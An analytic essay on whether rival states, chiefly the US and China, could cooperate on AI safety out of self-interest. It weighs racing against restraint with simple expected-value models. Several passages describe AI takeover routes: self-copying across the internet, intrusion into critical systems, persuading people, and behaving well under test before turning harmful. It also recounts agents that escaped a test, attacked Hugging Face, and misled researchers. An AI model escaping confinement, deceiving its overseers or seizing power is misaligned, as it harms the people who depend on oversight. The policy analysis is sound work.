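# Enlightened self-interest as a basis for AI safety cooperation between rival states

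## The argument and the kind of self-interest it appeals to

Enlightened self-interest is an actor's own interest judged over the long run, taking into account how others will react. Several writers argue that it could be a basis for rival governments to cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) safety without trusting or liking each other. They reason that an AI system that escaped human control would harm every country, including the one that built it, so each government has a selfish reason to help prevent such an escape, even if its help also benefits a rival. Greminger (2026), director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that a "shared instinct for self-preservation" may make cooperation possible, referring chiefly to the United States and China.

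### Basic terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that researchers have no agreed definition of it and that nobody is certain it is possible. Some authors write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

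A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may specify the wrong goals, or they may specify the right ones but the system may learn an inaccurate version of them in training. Even a mistake that looks harmless can be dangerous, because more resources and better defences against interference help with almost any goal. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that such a system might behave well while it is weak and being tested, then cause great harm once it has become powerful.

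Loss of control means that no human institution can correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what somebody tells it to do. Nuclear weapons are only partly comparable because they need people to operate them, whereas Katzke and Futerman note that much of a superintelligence's military value would lie in its ability to act by itself.

Racing means developing superintelligence as fast as possible to get there before a rival, sacrificing some safety. Restraint means slowing or stopping that work for the sake of safety, and a moratorium is an agreed halt. Racing is attractive because it offers the hope of a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Shulman and Armstrong explain how a short lead in time could become a decisive advantage. The first five nuclear powers tested their first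 bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI systems took over AI research and sped it up enormously, a rival trailing by only months could be many generations of technology behind. More computing power lets AI systems run faster or in more copies, which speeds up the work but also makes it less safe, because people can no longer supervise it in detail.

The United States and China are the usual rivals in this literature because few other states have the AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories that such a project would need. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies are best placed to run one, with China a possible competitor. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also focuses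 on these two countries, as do opponents of AI arms control such as Dodge and Hochberg, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Companies do most of the building today, but an early essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, predicted that governments would eventually dominate because they could outspend any private firm once they took the matter seriously. Some leaders already talk about a race. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," Donald Trump told reporters in July 2026, in remarks quoted by Greminger.

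### Six premises

Writers who make the case for self-interested cooperation seldom lay out all its parts. In full it has six premises.

1. Loss of control would harm every state, its builder included.
2. Leaders rank that outcome below losing the race to their rival.
3. Racing raises the probability of loss of control, and joint restraint lowers it.
4. Leaders believe all this and know that their rivals believe it too.
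5. The danger falls within the time that leaders care about.
6. The parties can make cooperation safe enough against cheating.

If all six are true, each government does better by its own lights to cooperate than to race.

A shared danger alone does not give a government enough reason to hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders believe that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. They believe that if they refrain, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese domination. Leaders who think those two outcomes equally bad will build, because 10 is less than 20, even though they know they are risking human survival.

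Suppose instead that leaders consider loss of control worse than Chinese domination, and assume for simplicity that China would keep control of whatever it built. Let Chinese domination be a loss of 1 and loss of control a loss of L. Leaving aside any gain from winning, building has an expected loss of 0.1 × L and refraining has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1. Refraining is the better choice only if L is greater than 2, so leaders would have to consider loss of control more than twice as bad as Chinese domination. Roussel and colleagues' formal model gives a similar result: a halt serves a state's interest only when the harm from losing control is high enough relative to the prize and the other variables.

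The example also takes China's conduct as fixed, although an agreement would aim to change it. If a treaty cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 per cent to 5, even leaders who thought both endings equally bad would refrain. A strong fear of losing control can therefore partly make up for weak verification (checking that the other party is keeping an agreement), and vice versa. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a popular version of Katzke and Futerman's paper in AI Frontiers, likewise argues that the worse the consequences of a race, the more imperfection in verification each side can tolerate.

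The premise about belief is separate from the premises about the danger because governments act on the risk they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues stress, and they may perceive it wrongly. The premise also covers what each government believes about its rival, because a government that fears loss of control may still race if it thinks its rival does not share the fear and will press on.

The argument for an agreement needs fewer premises when each side gives up less. For example, two governments might agree to warn each other of serious accidents and exchange some testing methods. Neither leaves the AI race, so their leaders need not prefer losing it to losing control of AI. Each leader must believe that an accident in one country could harm the other and that the exchange makes an accident less likely, but can remain unsure whether the other believes this. The danger must also fall within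 the time they care about, though a measure that requires little effort may be worthwhile even to a leader who discounts the future heavily. Protection against cheating matters less than it would in a more demanding agreement, because breaking this one would not give either side a great lead.

A moratorium needs all six premises, most of them in a strong form. Each government immediately gives up its chance of winning to avoid a future harm that may never come. Its leaders must either fear loss of control much more than coming second or have great confidence in the verification, and they must expect the other side to reason the same way. Cheating is also far more serious. Shulman and Armstrong observe that states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty afterwards, but a state that secretly achieved runaway AI progress might be strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

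### Tocqueville and Keohane on self-interest

Writers applied the idea of enlightened self-interest to citizens before they applied it to states. In *Democracy In America*, his 1830s study of the United States, Tocqueville called it "interest rightly understood". He reported that American moralists called for sacrifices because they were as necessary to those who made them as to those who benefited, not because sacrifice is noble. "Every American will sacrifice a portion of his private interests to preserve the rest," he wrote, while Europeans tried to keep the whole and often lost it. The case for AI cooperation has the same structure. A state gives up some speed, or its chance of a decisive advantage, to keep everything else it has.

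Tocqueville thought that interest rightly understood produces small daily acts of self-denial but no great acts of self-sacrifice. That is more encouraging for modest agreements than for a moratorium, which would require a state to give up a great deal at once. He also held that people have to learn where their interest lies, and he ended his chapter with a plea for education. The leaders of rival states can likewise fail to see a real danger that they all share.

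His citizens lived under one government, with courts to hold them to their bargains. States have no such authority above them. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asked why governments that pursue their own interests often keep international rules even when they could gain by breaking them. In answer, he distinguishes a government's myopic self-interest, which is whatever brings the highest expected value on one issue taken in isolation, from its farsighted self-interest, which includes the effects on other issues. Keohane imagines a government under pressure from domestic makers of nuts and bolts to restrict imports. On that issue alone, the government would gain from a quota. But the quota would break trade rules, and other governments might respond by closing their markets to the country's semiconductors, so the government may do better to refuse.

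In Keohane's definition, self-interest is short-sighted when a state considers only the issue at hand. The argument for AI safety cooperation requires states to look beyond that issue and also to consider the long term. The threat of retaliation supports this argument less, because it deters cheating only when the parties will deal with each other again and the victim can still retaliate. Both conditions may fail if one state succeeds in racing to a decisive advantage, or if all sides lose control of AI.

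Keohane also distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Harmony exists when the policies each government pursues without regard to the others still help them reach their goals. Cooperation requires governments to adjust their policies to one another, and it arises only when those policies conflict or might conflict. "Without the specter of conflict, there is no need to cooperate," he writes. On this view, rivalry between Washington and Beijing is the normal setting for cooperation. If both feared superintelligence so much that each would stop developing it regardless of what the other did, they would be in harmony and would not need a treaty.

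### An outcome both sides want to avoid

In *Coordination and collaboration*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) describes more exactly what two such rivals have in common by separating dilemmas of common interests from dilemmas of common aversions. In a dilemma of common interests, states acting independently reach a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a dilemma of common aversions, the states want to avoid the same outcome but disagree about which alternative is best.

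Two drivers approaching a crossing have a common aversion. Neither wants a collision, though each would like to go first. A traffic light decides who goes first, and it hardly needs police because a driver who runs a red light risks an immediate crash. Stein reserves the term "self-enforcing" for rules like this, where the harm to the violator is immediate and comes from the breach itself rather than from retaliation by others.

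To cooperate on AI, the United States and China need only agree that a superintelligence outside anyone's control would be worse than the other possible outcomes. This is a narrow basis, but they can share it even if they disagree about who should lead in AI or what kind of world it should bring about.

A rule against racing would be harder to follow than a traffic light, because a state that races on does not crash at once. It runs a higher risk and may come out ahead. This is closer to Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Stein counts Chicken among the common aversions but notes that the compromise in which both swerve does not enforce itself. It is each driver's second choice, since either would do better to drive on while the other swerved. Players who want that compromise therefore need assurances against defection.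 They need much less if the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Stein suggests that it may then be enough for each to know the other's preferences, and he mentions extradition treaties as arrangements that supply such assurance. The shared aversion gives two rivals a reason to seek a deal in either game, but whether the deal would last depends on which game they are in.

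### Altruism, humanity, friendship and coercion

Enlightened self-interest gives each state its own reason to prefer that nobody build superintelligence, if building it carries a real chance of war, loss of control or upheaval at home. The argument doesn't require a government to care about the other country's people for their own sake, and it differs from an appeal to humanity. Katzke and Futerman illustrate that appeal with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere and end mankind. They call this position extreme and don't rely on it. They quote Nathan Sears, who connects national interest to the interest of humanity by arguing that no nation can outlive humanity, so a threat to humanity is also a threat to national survival.

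The perspectives still differ in whose interests they count. Shulman and Armstrong give extinction special moral weight because it would prevent all future generations from existing. A purely self-interested government can ignore those generations and still have reason to act if its own people and institutions are in danger. It will probably give up less for safety than a government that also considers future generations.

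The argument doesn't require the states to be friends either. Greminger expects that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get strategic rivals to negotiate, and he cites agreements on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation between states with fundamentally different views of the world. Coercion is harder to separate from self-interest, since a state that gives in to a threat also acts for its own good, and Keohane counts threats among the ordinary means of securing cooperation. The useful distinction is the source of the harm. If China slowed its AI work because the United States had threatened to sabotage it, China would be avoiding harm from the United States, whereas in the argument discussed here both states are avoiding harm from the AI system itself.

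Suppose an American laboratory finds a way to detect that an AI system is concealing its aims during tests. The American government shares the method with China only because an accident in a Chinese laboratory would reach American territory through shared networks. Chinese citizens benefit, but if the accident could be confined to China, the American government would keep the method to itself, whereas an altruistic government would still share it. The American government also would not share the method to protect a third country, as a government acting for humanity would. China has made no threats, and relations between the two countries may be as bad as ever.

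The gift is therefore self-interested, and it is farsighted in Keohane's sense, because a government looking only at the race would have kept the method secret. The argument for it depends on few of the six premises. Washington has to believe that a Chinese accident would affect the United States and that the method makes such an accident less likely. It does not have to prefer defeat to loss of control, know what Beijing believes, or rely on a promise that Beijing could break. But a method that makes AI systems safer may also make them more dependable, and so more useful. If China used it to race faster, the gift could increase the risk that Washington wanted to reduce. A self-interested government would look closely at that possibility and share methods selectively.

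### From 2009 to 2026

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) is an early treatment of the argument. Several writers had already proposed slowing AI research by regulation, and others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, as it had defeated efforts against nuclear proliferation. Shulman examined how far the nuclear comparison holds. In 2011, he and Stuart Armstrong made the case from self-interest. They argued that an accidental AI disaster would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go to one state. Governments would therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. They also warned that history offers little guidance on whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avert a global catastrophe. The Manhattan Project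 scientists considered the danger of igniting the atmosphere but judged it extremely improbable, so nobody had to make that choice.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave later authors much of their vocabulary. Katzke and Futerman cite it in defining their subject, as do Roussel and colleagues. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which several teams skimp on safety to be the first to build powerful AI. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger in this model. The model describes the problem that self-interested cooperation is supposed to solve.

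Explicit versions of this argument are recent. Katzke and Futerman published their case against racing in December 2024, and the popular version of April 2025 urged Washington and Beijing to recognise a shared interest in avoiding a race. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be made safe and strong public support for building it. Critics replied that any state that stopped would hand the advantage to its rival. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues answered with the fullest argument so far that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. They treat loss of control as a "public cost" that falls on developer and rival alike, and allow that cost to exceed anything a state could gain by winning. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently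 appears limited. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute.

Greminger asked for less in a later essay, published in August 2026. He endorses a light framework of shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and collective responses. The dangers he lists include cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as loss of control. Governments could accept such a framework without deciding whether they would rather lose the race than lose control. Dodge and Hochberg had rejected AI arms control weeks earlier. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is also what makes racing attractive.

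## Whether loss of control would harm every state

The argument for self-interested cooperation starts from the claim that an AI system outside anyone's control would harm the state that built it as well as that state's rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the reasoning many writers give for this claim. Most goals that a superintelligence might pursue require energy, computing equipment and other material resources, so it would eventually divert resources that people need to live. This reasoning applies whichever country built the system. For example, if an American-built system needed as much electricity as it could get, it would have no reason to leave American power stations alone.

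In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers of a race between the United States and China: a country may lose to its rival, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. Defeat would hurt one side and benefit the other, while a war would hurt both, though perhaps unequally. Loss of control could endanger everyone's survival. They add that the AI need not be hostile, since it could harm people as a by-product of whatever else it was doing. They conclude that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence.

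### Katzke and Futerman's internal critique

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without estimating how likely loss of control is. They take the assumptions of people who want the United States to race and ask what else follows. One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, wrote that whoever has it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." The case for racing also assumes that governments understand this and care most about their own survival, because otherwise they would not feel compelled to race.

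Critics of racing argue that a superintelligence could give a state a decisive advantage only if it could overcome the armed forces of a great power, including its nuclear deterrent. If the American government lost control of a system that could do this to China, the United States would be exposed to it too, and nobody would be directing it. Advocates of racing therefore cannot consistently describe superintelligence as strong enough to defeat China and treat its escape as an ordinary industrial accident.

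Katzke and Futerman then argue that the same assumption makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up through their own projects or by stealing research, or could intervene before the leader finished if they saw that they were going to lose. A decisive advantage is more plausible if capabilities jump, as they might once AI systems took over AI research. But methods for controlling one system might fail on one many times more capable, and a jump would leave developers little time to invent new methods. A race would make this worse by drawing people and money away from research on control.

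The paper's summary says that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage "only" if its capabilities grew extremely fast. According to a footnote, a leader might also pull away through slow but sustained progress, though this is less likely. The footnote's version is easier to defend, but it allows advocates of racing to hope for growth that is slow enough to control and still fast enough to win.

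The argument about harm also has a gap. A state that used superintelligence to defeat a rival would have factories, satellites, missiles and soldiers to carry out the system's plans. An escaped system would start without most of these and would have to acquire them. Rendall and colleagues describe ways it might do this, such as copying itself across the internet, breaking into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuading people to help. They also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. Rivalry between states would then help the system escape.

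Katzke and Futerman show that a system powerful enough to justify a race could threaten its builder if it escaped. The actual threat would depend on the system's goals and the means it could obtain. Their critique does not apply to someone who never believed that winning would bring a decisive advantage, although such a person has much less reason to race.

### Hinton and Aguirre

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that no country wants AI to dominate humanity, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. MIT Sloan reported that he said on another occasion that an AI takeover would be "bad for all of us".

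Hinton infers this from the position governments are in and does not cite statements by their leaders. The inference is reasonable, since it is hard to think of a government that would want an AI system to remove it from power. But almost every government also wants to avoid war, and governments still accept some risk of it to pursue other aims. Hinton's claim leaves open how much a government would give up to prevent an AI takeover.

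Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, goes further, arguing that superintelligence would not give its builder lasting power. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) describes full AGI as combining intelligence, generality and autonomy, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A superintelligence might operate hundreds of times faster than a person and handle far more information at once. In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, he argues that such systems will give their users less and less power and "more and more absorb power". He therefore calls the race to build them self-defeating.

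A state could lose control to AI without any revolt by the machine. A general who uses AI to read radar images still makes the decisions. If an AI system plans the whole campaign, and the enemy's system works so fast that he has no time to check the plan, he keeps his rank but can only approve what his own system proposes. A government that used AI the same way in its economy and diplomacy could lose control in stages, and each stage might look like a sensible response to competition.

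Katzke and Futerman leave open the possibility that a state could win the race and keep control of the result. Aguirre expects the winner to end up in conflict with a system faster and more capable than it is, and the constraints it imposed at the start to fail. If he is right, loss of control would harm even the state that built the system, probably before any other. But he has to show that no constraint could last, and because nobody can yet test that on a superintelligence, a government that trusts its engineers will not accept it on his word.

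### If control proves possible

Those engineers might be right. Developers will probably build a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and they can learn from the failures of the weaker ones. Companies and armies have good reason to pay for control, because an AI system that ignores instructions is of little use to them. Rapid progress might even help, since AI systems that can do AI research could also research control. Even Hinton, who doubts that people can dominate systems cleverer than themselves, told GZERO Media (2025) that designers might give AI something like "maternal instincts" towards humanity.

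Aschenbrenner turned this hope into an argument for racing. If control requires some extra months of work, a country will have time for it only if it is comfortably ahead of its rival. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China refrains from attacking while it falls behind and Washington uses its lead for safety work once it has one. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also note that current AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so good results from weaker systems could mislead developers about stronger ones.

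These replies give reasons to doubt that a racing state would achieve control, but they do not show that control is impossible. If control proved easy, losing it would still harm every state, but it would be unlikely, so governments would have little reason to make sacrifices to prevent it. The case for racing would also be stronger, because the winner could expect to keep what it had won. The possibility that control is easy is therefore the most awkward objection to the premise for advocates of cooperation.

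Another objection is that AI systems may escape control but would not do much harm. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often settle into arrangements other than conquest. The essay predicts that a misaligned AGI would cooperate with people or avoid them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks whether people would lose their power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines the idea, central to many warnings, that power is useful for almost any goal and that AI systems will therefore seek it.

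This objection matters a great deal for human survival, but less for governments. A state exists to make and enforce decisions within its territory. If an AI system that nobody could stop left people in peace, governments would last only as long as the system allowed. Leaders who care most about their state's independence, as the case for racing assumes they do, would consider that a disaster even if nobody died.

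### If there is no decisive advantage

In the collection by Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will give any state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. To gain one, a state would need either to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, and the enemy could make it harder with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear bombs into cities. Fearon points out that North Korea, despite its tiny economy, is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

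Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports a similar argument that even if a superintelligence used swarms of miniature drones to block missile launchers, dozens of warheads might still work, and the victim would probably fire them.

If Fearon is right, Katzke and Futerman's critique starts from a mistaken assumption, but the decisive advantage that advocates of racing hope to gain is also unlikely. He concludes that it is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or preventive attacks. He argues that racing would still make little sense if AI could do anything the laws of physics permit, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers.

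His argument does not rule out a catastrophe from loss of control. He writes that he has no "considered views" on AI systems that threaten global security through their own agency. Nuclear deterrence would also work differently against such a system. A government hesitates to attack a nuclear power because retaliation could destroy its own cities. An escaped AI has no cities to lose, and if its copies were running on computers in many countries, retaliation would have no obvious target. The United States could bomb data centres, but that would destroy its own infrastructure or other countries'.

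Fearon describes other limits that would hold back an escaped system as much as a government. A weapon design is useless until somebody builds factories, organises production and makes thousands of practical decisions. Without human helpers, an AI would be slow to do this. But he concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, and persuasion doesn't require factories. Turning a nuclear commander against his own country would be extremely hard, but an escaped system might only need to persuade ordinary people to help it.

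Fearon also doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since people cannot currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat may be hard to imagine yet likely enough to matter. They note that nobody could have described a virus before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

### Failures that hurt one side more

The first serious failures will probably involve systems well below superintelligence. They may do most of their harm in the country that deployed the AI, because governments and companies connect AI to their own networks, which people nearby depend on. The Romanian agency Mediafax reported in *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* (2026) that Hinton expects an accident on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of 2027. His examples are an attack on the electricity supply that causes a massive power failure and an incident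 that paralyses the financial system for a week. He thinks a country could recover from either.

A state might welcome a loss-of-control accident in a rival country. If an American system brought down the American power grid, China might lose some trade but gain ground in the AI race. The American government would have strong reason to be careful, but China would have little reason to help prevent the accident. It would have more reason to help if the failure could spread through shared software or markets, or if it expected the next one to be worse. The premise that loss of control harms every state therefore holds for some accidents of this size but not for others.

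Advocates of racing cannot easily extend this point to superintelligence. They expect the system to defeat China's armed forces across the Pacific when the US government orders it to, so they need to explain why the harm would stay within the United States if the system acted without orders. They could answer that the system would need American missiles and satellites to attack China, and that humans would still control those. But this requires denying the system control of the weapons, and much of its military value would come from letting it use them on its own.

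### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated.

Hundreds of agents took part, and Hinton said that such an event "used to be the domain of science fiction", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. In Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, he also said that the agents had worked together and tried to mislead researchers about what they were doing.

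Mediafax reported that Hinton has also compared the intrusion to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. By that comparison, the intrusion was a smaller precursor to the Chernobyl-scale accident he expects.

The intrusion is good evidence that a failure can harm others who had no part in the work. It is weaker evidence that the harm can cross national borders, because an American developer's agents harmed another American company, Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. But Hugging Face serves developers around the world, including Chinese ones, and the agents reached it over the same internet those customers use. The same failure could have reached a foreign company or ministry, and that government might have taken it for a deliberate American attack.

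The incident also bears on arguments about misalignment, because the agents cooperated on a large scale to pursue a goal that OpenAI did not intend. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. But the test required the agents to hack, and they went wrong in their choice of target. Reward in a test is also a much narrower aim than power over people.

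The incident makes it harder to assume that developers can rely on a test environment to confine the systems inside it. A far more capable system would presumably be harder to confine, and Common Dreams reported Hinton's warning that people would get no second chance if AI took over. But none of the agents was a superintelligence, so the incident cannot show that people would be unable to stop one. Nor does it show that more capable systems would behave worse, since developers may learn from the failure.

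### What the rivals do not share

Hinton limits his claim to a takeover by AI. In Shanghai he said that countries were unlikely to cooperate on cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons or fake videos that manipulate public opinion. According to Inc. Russia's summary of his interview with the *South China Morning Post*, American and Chinese interests align on preventing a takeover but diverge on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, because each country may want to use these against the other.

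Misuse by terrorists is different. Fearon worries mainly that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and he thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing that. Even this interest has limits, because much of the knowledge that would help a terrorist also has valuable civilian uses.

The sharpest division is over whom a superintelligence should obey. An aligned system pursues the goals of its developers or users, who may all work for one government. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that puts their own interests ahead of humanity's. An American superintelligence that perfectly followed the US government's orders would be a success for alignment research but could be a disaster for China. Delaney observes that China would be no better off if a misaligned system disempowered both countries than if the United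 States gained a decisive advantage.

Suppose Chinese leaders expect the United States to build a superintelligence first, with a 30 per cent chance that it will escape control and a 70 per cent chance that it will obey Washington and give the United States mastery over China. If American researchers eliminated the risk of escape, the chance of American mastery would rise to 100 per cent. Chinese leaders would gain from this only if they thought an escape worse than American mastery, and even then they would face certain defeat.

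Solving alignment would also change Washington's reasons. In the earlier example, building a superintelligence carried a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and leaders held back if they feared that outcome enough. If that chance were zero, the fear would no longer give them a reason to hold back. They would still face a 20 per cent chance of China building one if they refrained, so they would build. The rivals would lose the danger that gave them a reason to cooperate, but they would still be competing for power.

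A solution to alignment would end the common danger only once everybody who could build a superintelligence used it. Rendall and colleagues argue that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a developer in a hurry might know how to align its system but skip the work. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. They also warn that an aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Washington and Beijing could therefore solve alignment in their own laboratories and still share an interest in how other developers behaved.

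Two other dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe would also remain even if states could control superintelligence. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before the project was finished, and it would have more reason to do so if the rival's superintelligence would be perfectly obedient. The few people who commanded such a system could also use it against their own country's institutions, for example in a coup. Both governments would have reason to avoid a war over superintelligence, but the threat would then come from each other.

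## Whether leaders would rather lose the race than lose control

A government can accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin it and still decide to race, if it thinks losing to its rival would be about as bad. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on leaders seeing loss of control as clearly worse. They could have this preference even if they consider the danger remote or rarely look beyond the next few years.

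### Four outcomes

Competition between the United States and China to build superintelligence could end in four main ways. From Washington's point of view they are:

- American victory: the United States builds a superintelligence first and keeps control of it.
- Joint restraint: both countries hold back and neither builds one.
- Chinese victory: China builds one first and keeps control of it.
- Loss of control: one of them builds a superintelligence that nobody can correct or stop.

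American leaders would presumably rank the first two highest, in one order or the other, and the last two lowest. The order of the top two affects how tempted they would be to cheat on an agreement. Their willingness to give up the race depends heavily on how they rank the bottom two, because a state that holds back accepts some risk of a rival's victory to reduce the risk of losing control.

It isn't enough for leaders to consider loss of control the worse of the two. They have to choose between risks, and a likely harm can outweigh a less likely one that is somewhat worse. Katzke and Futerman's example, with its 10 per cent chance of losing control if the United States builds and 20 per cent chance that China builds if it refrains, shows how much the distance matters. Let r be the badness of a Chinese victory relative to loss of control, so that r = 1 means the two are equally bad. Leaving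 aside any gain from winning, and assuming that China would keep control of its system, the United States builds when

0.10 < 0.20 × r

or in other words when r is greater than 0.5. At r = 0.6 the right-hand side is 0.12, and it builds, although its leaders would clearly rather lose to China than lose control. At r = 0.4 the figure falls to 0.08, and it holds back. Hinton's remark that no country wants AI to dominate humanity would be true of leaders at 0.6 as well as at 0.4.

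The assumption about Chinese control matters too. Katzke and Futerman allow that a Chinese project might itself end in loss of control. Suppose Washington thinks China has only an even chance of controlling what it builds. Refraining then carries a 10 per cent chance of loss of control and a further 10 per cent chance of Chinese victory. Building carries the same chance of loss of control and no chance of Chinese victory, so the United States builds, however small r is. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may therefore race even if it fears loss of control most.

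### When restraint is mutual

An agreement would aim to lower the 20 per cent chance that China builds. With the other assumptions unchanged, the United States holds back as long as r stays below these limits:

| Chance that China builds anyway | Limit for r |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 2% | 5 |

At r = 1.5, leaders consider a Chinese victory 1.5 times as bad as loss of control, which is the reverse of what the argument for cooperation assumes. They would still hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent. So with good enough verification, the argument does not depend on which of the two outcomes leaders consider worse.

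Katzke and Futerman treat being at an adversary's mercy and human extinction as equally bad for a state, yet they still think cooperation is possible. If both countries prefer, even mildly, that nobody build superintelligence, each mainly needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

Their conclusion is less secure if leaders also see benefits in winning. If joint restraint is worth 0, loss of control −1 and American victory v, then building is worth 0.9 × v − 0.1. If the United States refrains alone and r is 0.4, refraining is worth −0.08, so it holds back only if v is below about 0.022, which means victory would be less than a forty-fifth as good as loss of control would be bad. If China were certain to hold back, the limit would rise to a ninth, which is still a demanding condition for anyone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases, multiply the economy and end military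 threats. Leaders might therefore race in the hope of these benefits, even though they would much rather lose the race than lose control.

### Humanity, nation, regime and leader

The value of r also depends on whose interests leaders have in mind. Realist theorists hold that states put their own survival first. If no nation can outlive humanity, as the political scientist Nathan Sears argued, realists should expect states to eliminate threats to human existence. States have failed to do so, which Sears took as evidence against realism.

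Katzke and Futerman accept his premise but reject his conclusion. A state that removes a danger to humanity may expose itself to a more likely danger. For example, a nuclear power that disarmed alone might make human extinction slightly less likely and its own conquest much more likely. A government that cared only about the survival of the state could reasonably keep its weapons, and could build superintelligence for the same reason.

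This reply works because it counts conquest and extinction as equally bad. They may be equally bad for the state as an institution, since it ends in both cases, but its people die only in the second. For humanity as a whole, r is very low if loss of control means extinction, because a Chinese or American victory would leave most people alive, and their descendants might recover their freedom.

A nation has more to lose from a rival's victory than humanity does. Its citizens might survive but have no say in how they were governed. Defeated nations have often recovered, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. If the victor's rule were permanent, r would be higher than past defeats suggest.

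For a regime, r may be close to 1. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies could use AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage that the United States and its allies gained when the Soviet Union fell. The Soviet Communist Party lost power in that collapse, and China's Communist Party has little reason to think that a similar outcome would be much better for it than an AI takeover. Rendall and colleagues also note that Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead seemed to require Beijing either to give in to intimidation or to face disarmament and overthrow.

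A leader's personal interest can differ from all of these. An American president who lost the race might simply retire, whereas loss of control could kill him and his family. A ruler who expected a victorious enemy to imprison or execute him might see little difference between losing the race and losing control. Leaders may also gain more than their countries from winning, because they could use a superintelligence at home as well as abroad. In the popular version of their paper, published in AI Frontiers, Katzke and Futerman ask how Congress could oversee the people commanding a superintelligence or how courts could enforce rulings against them. The winning country's citizens might lose their liberty, and v might be negative for them, while their leader would gain enormous power.

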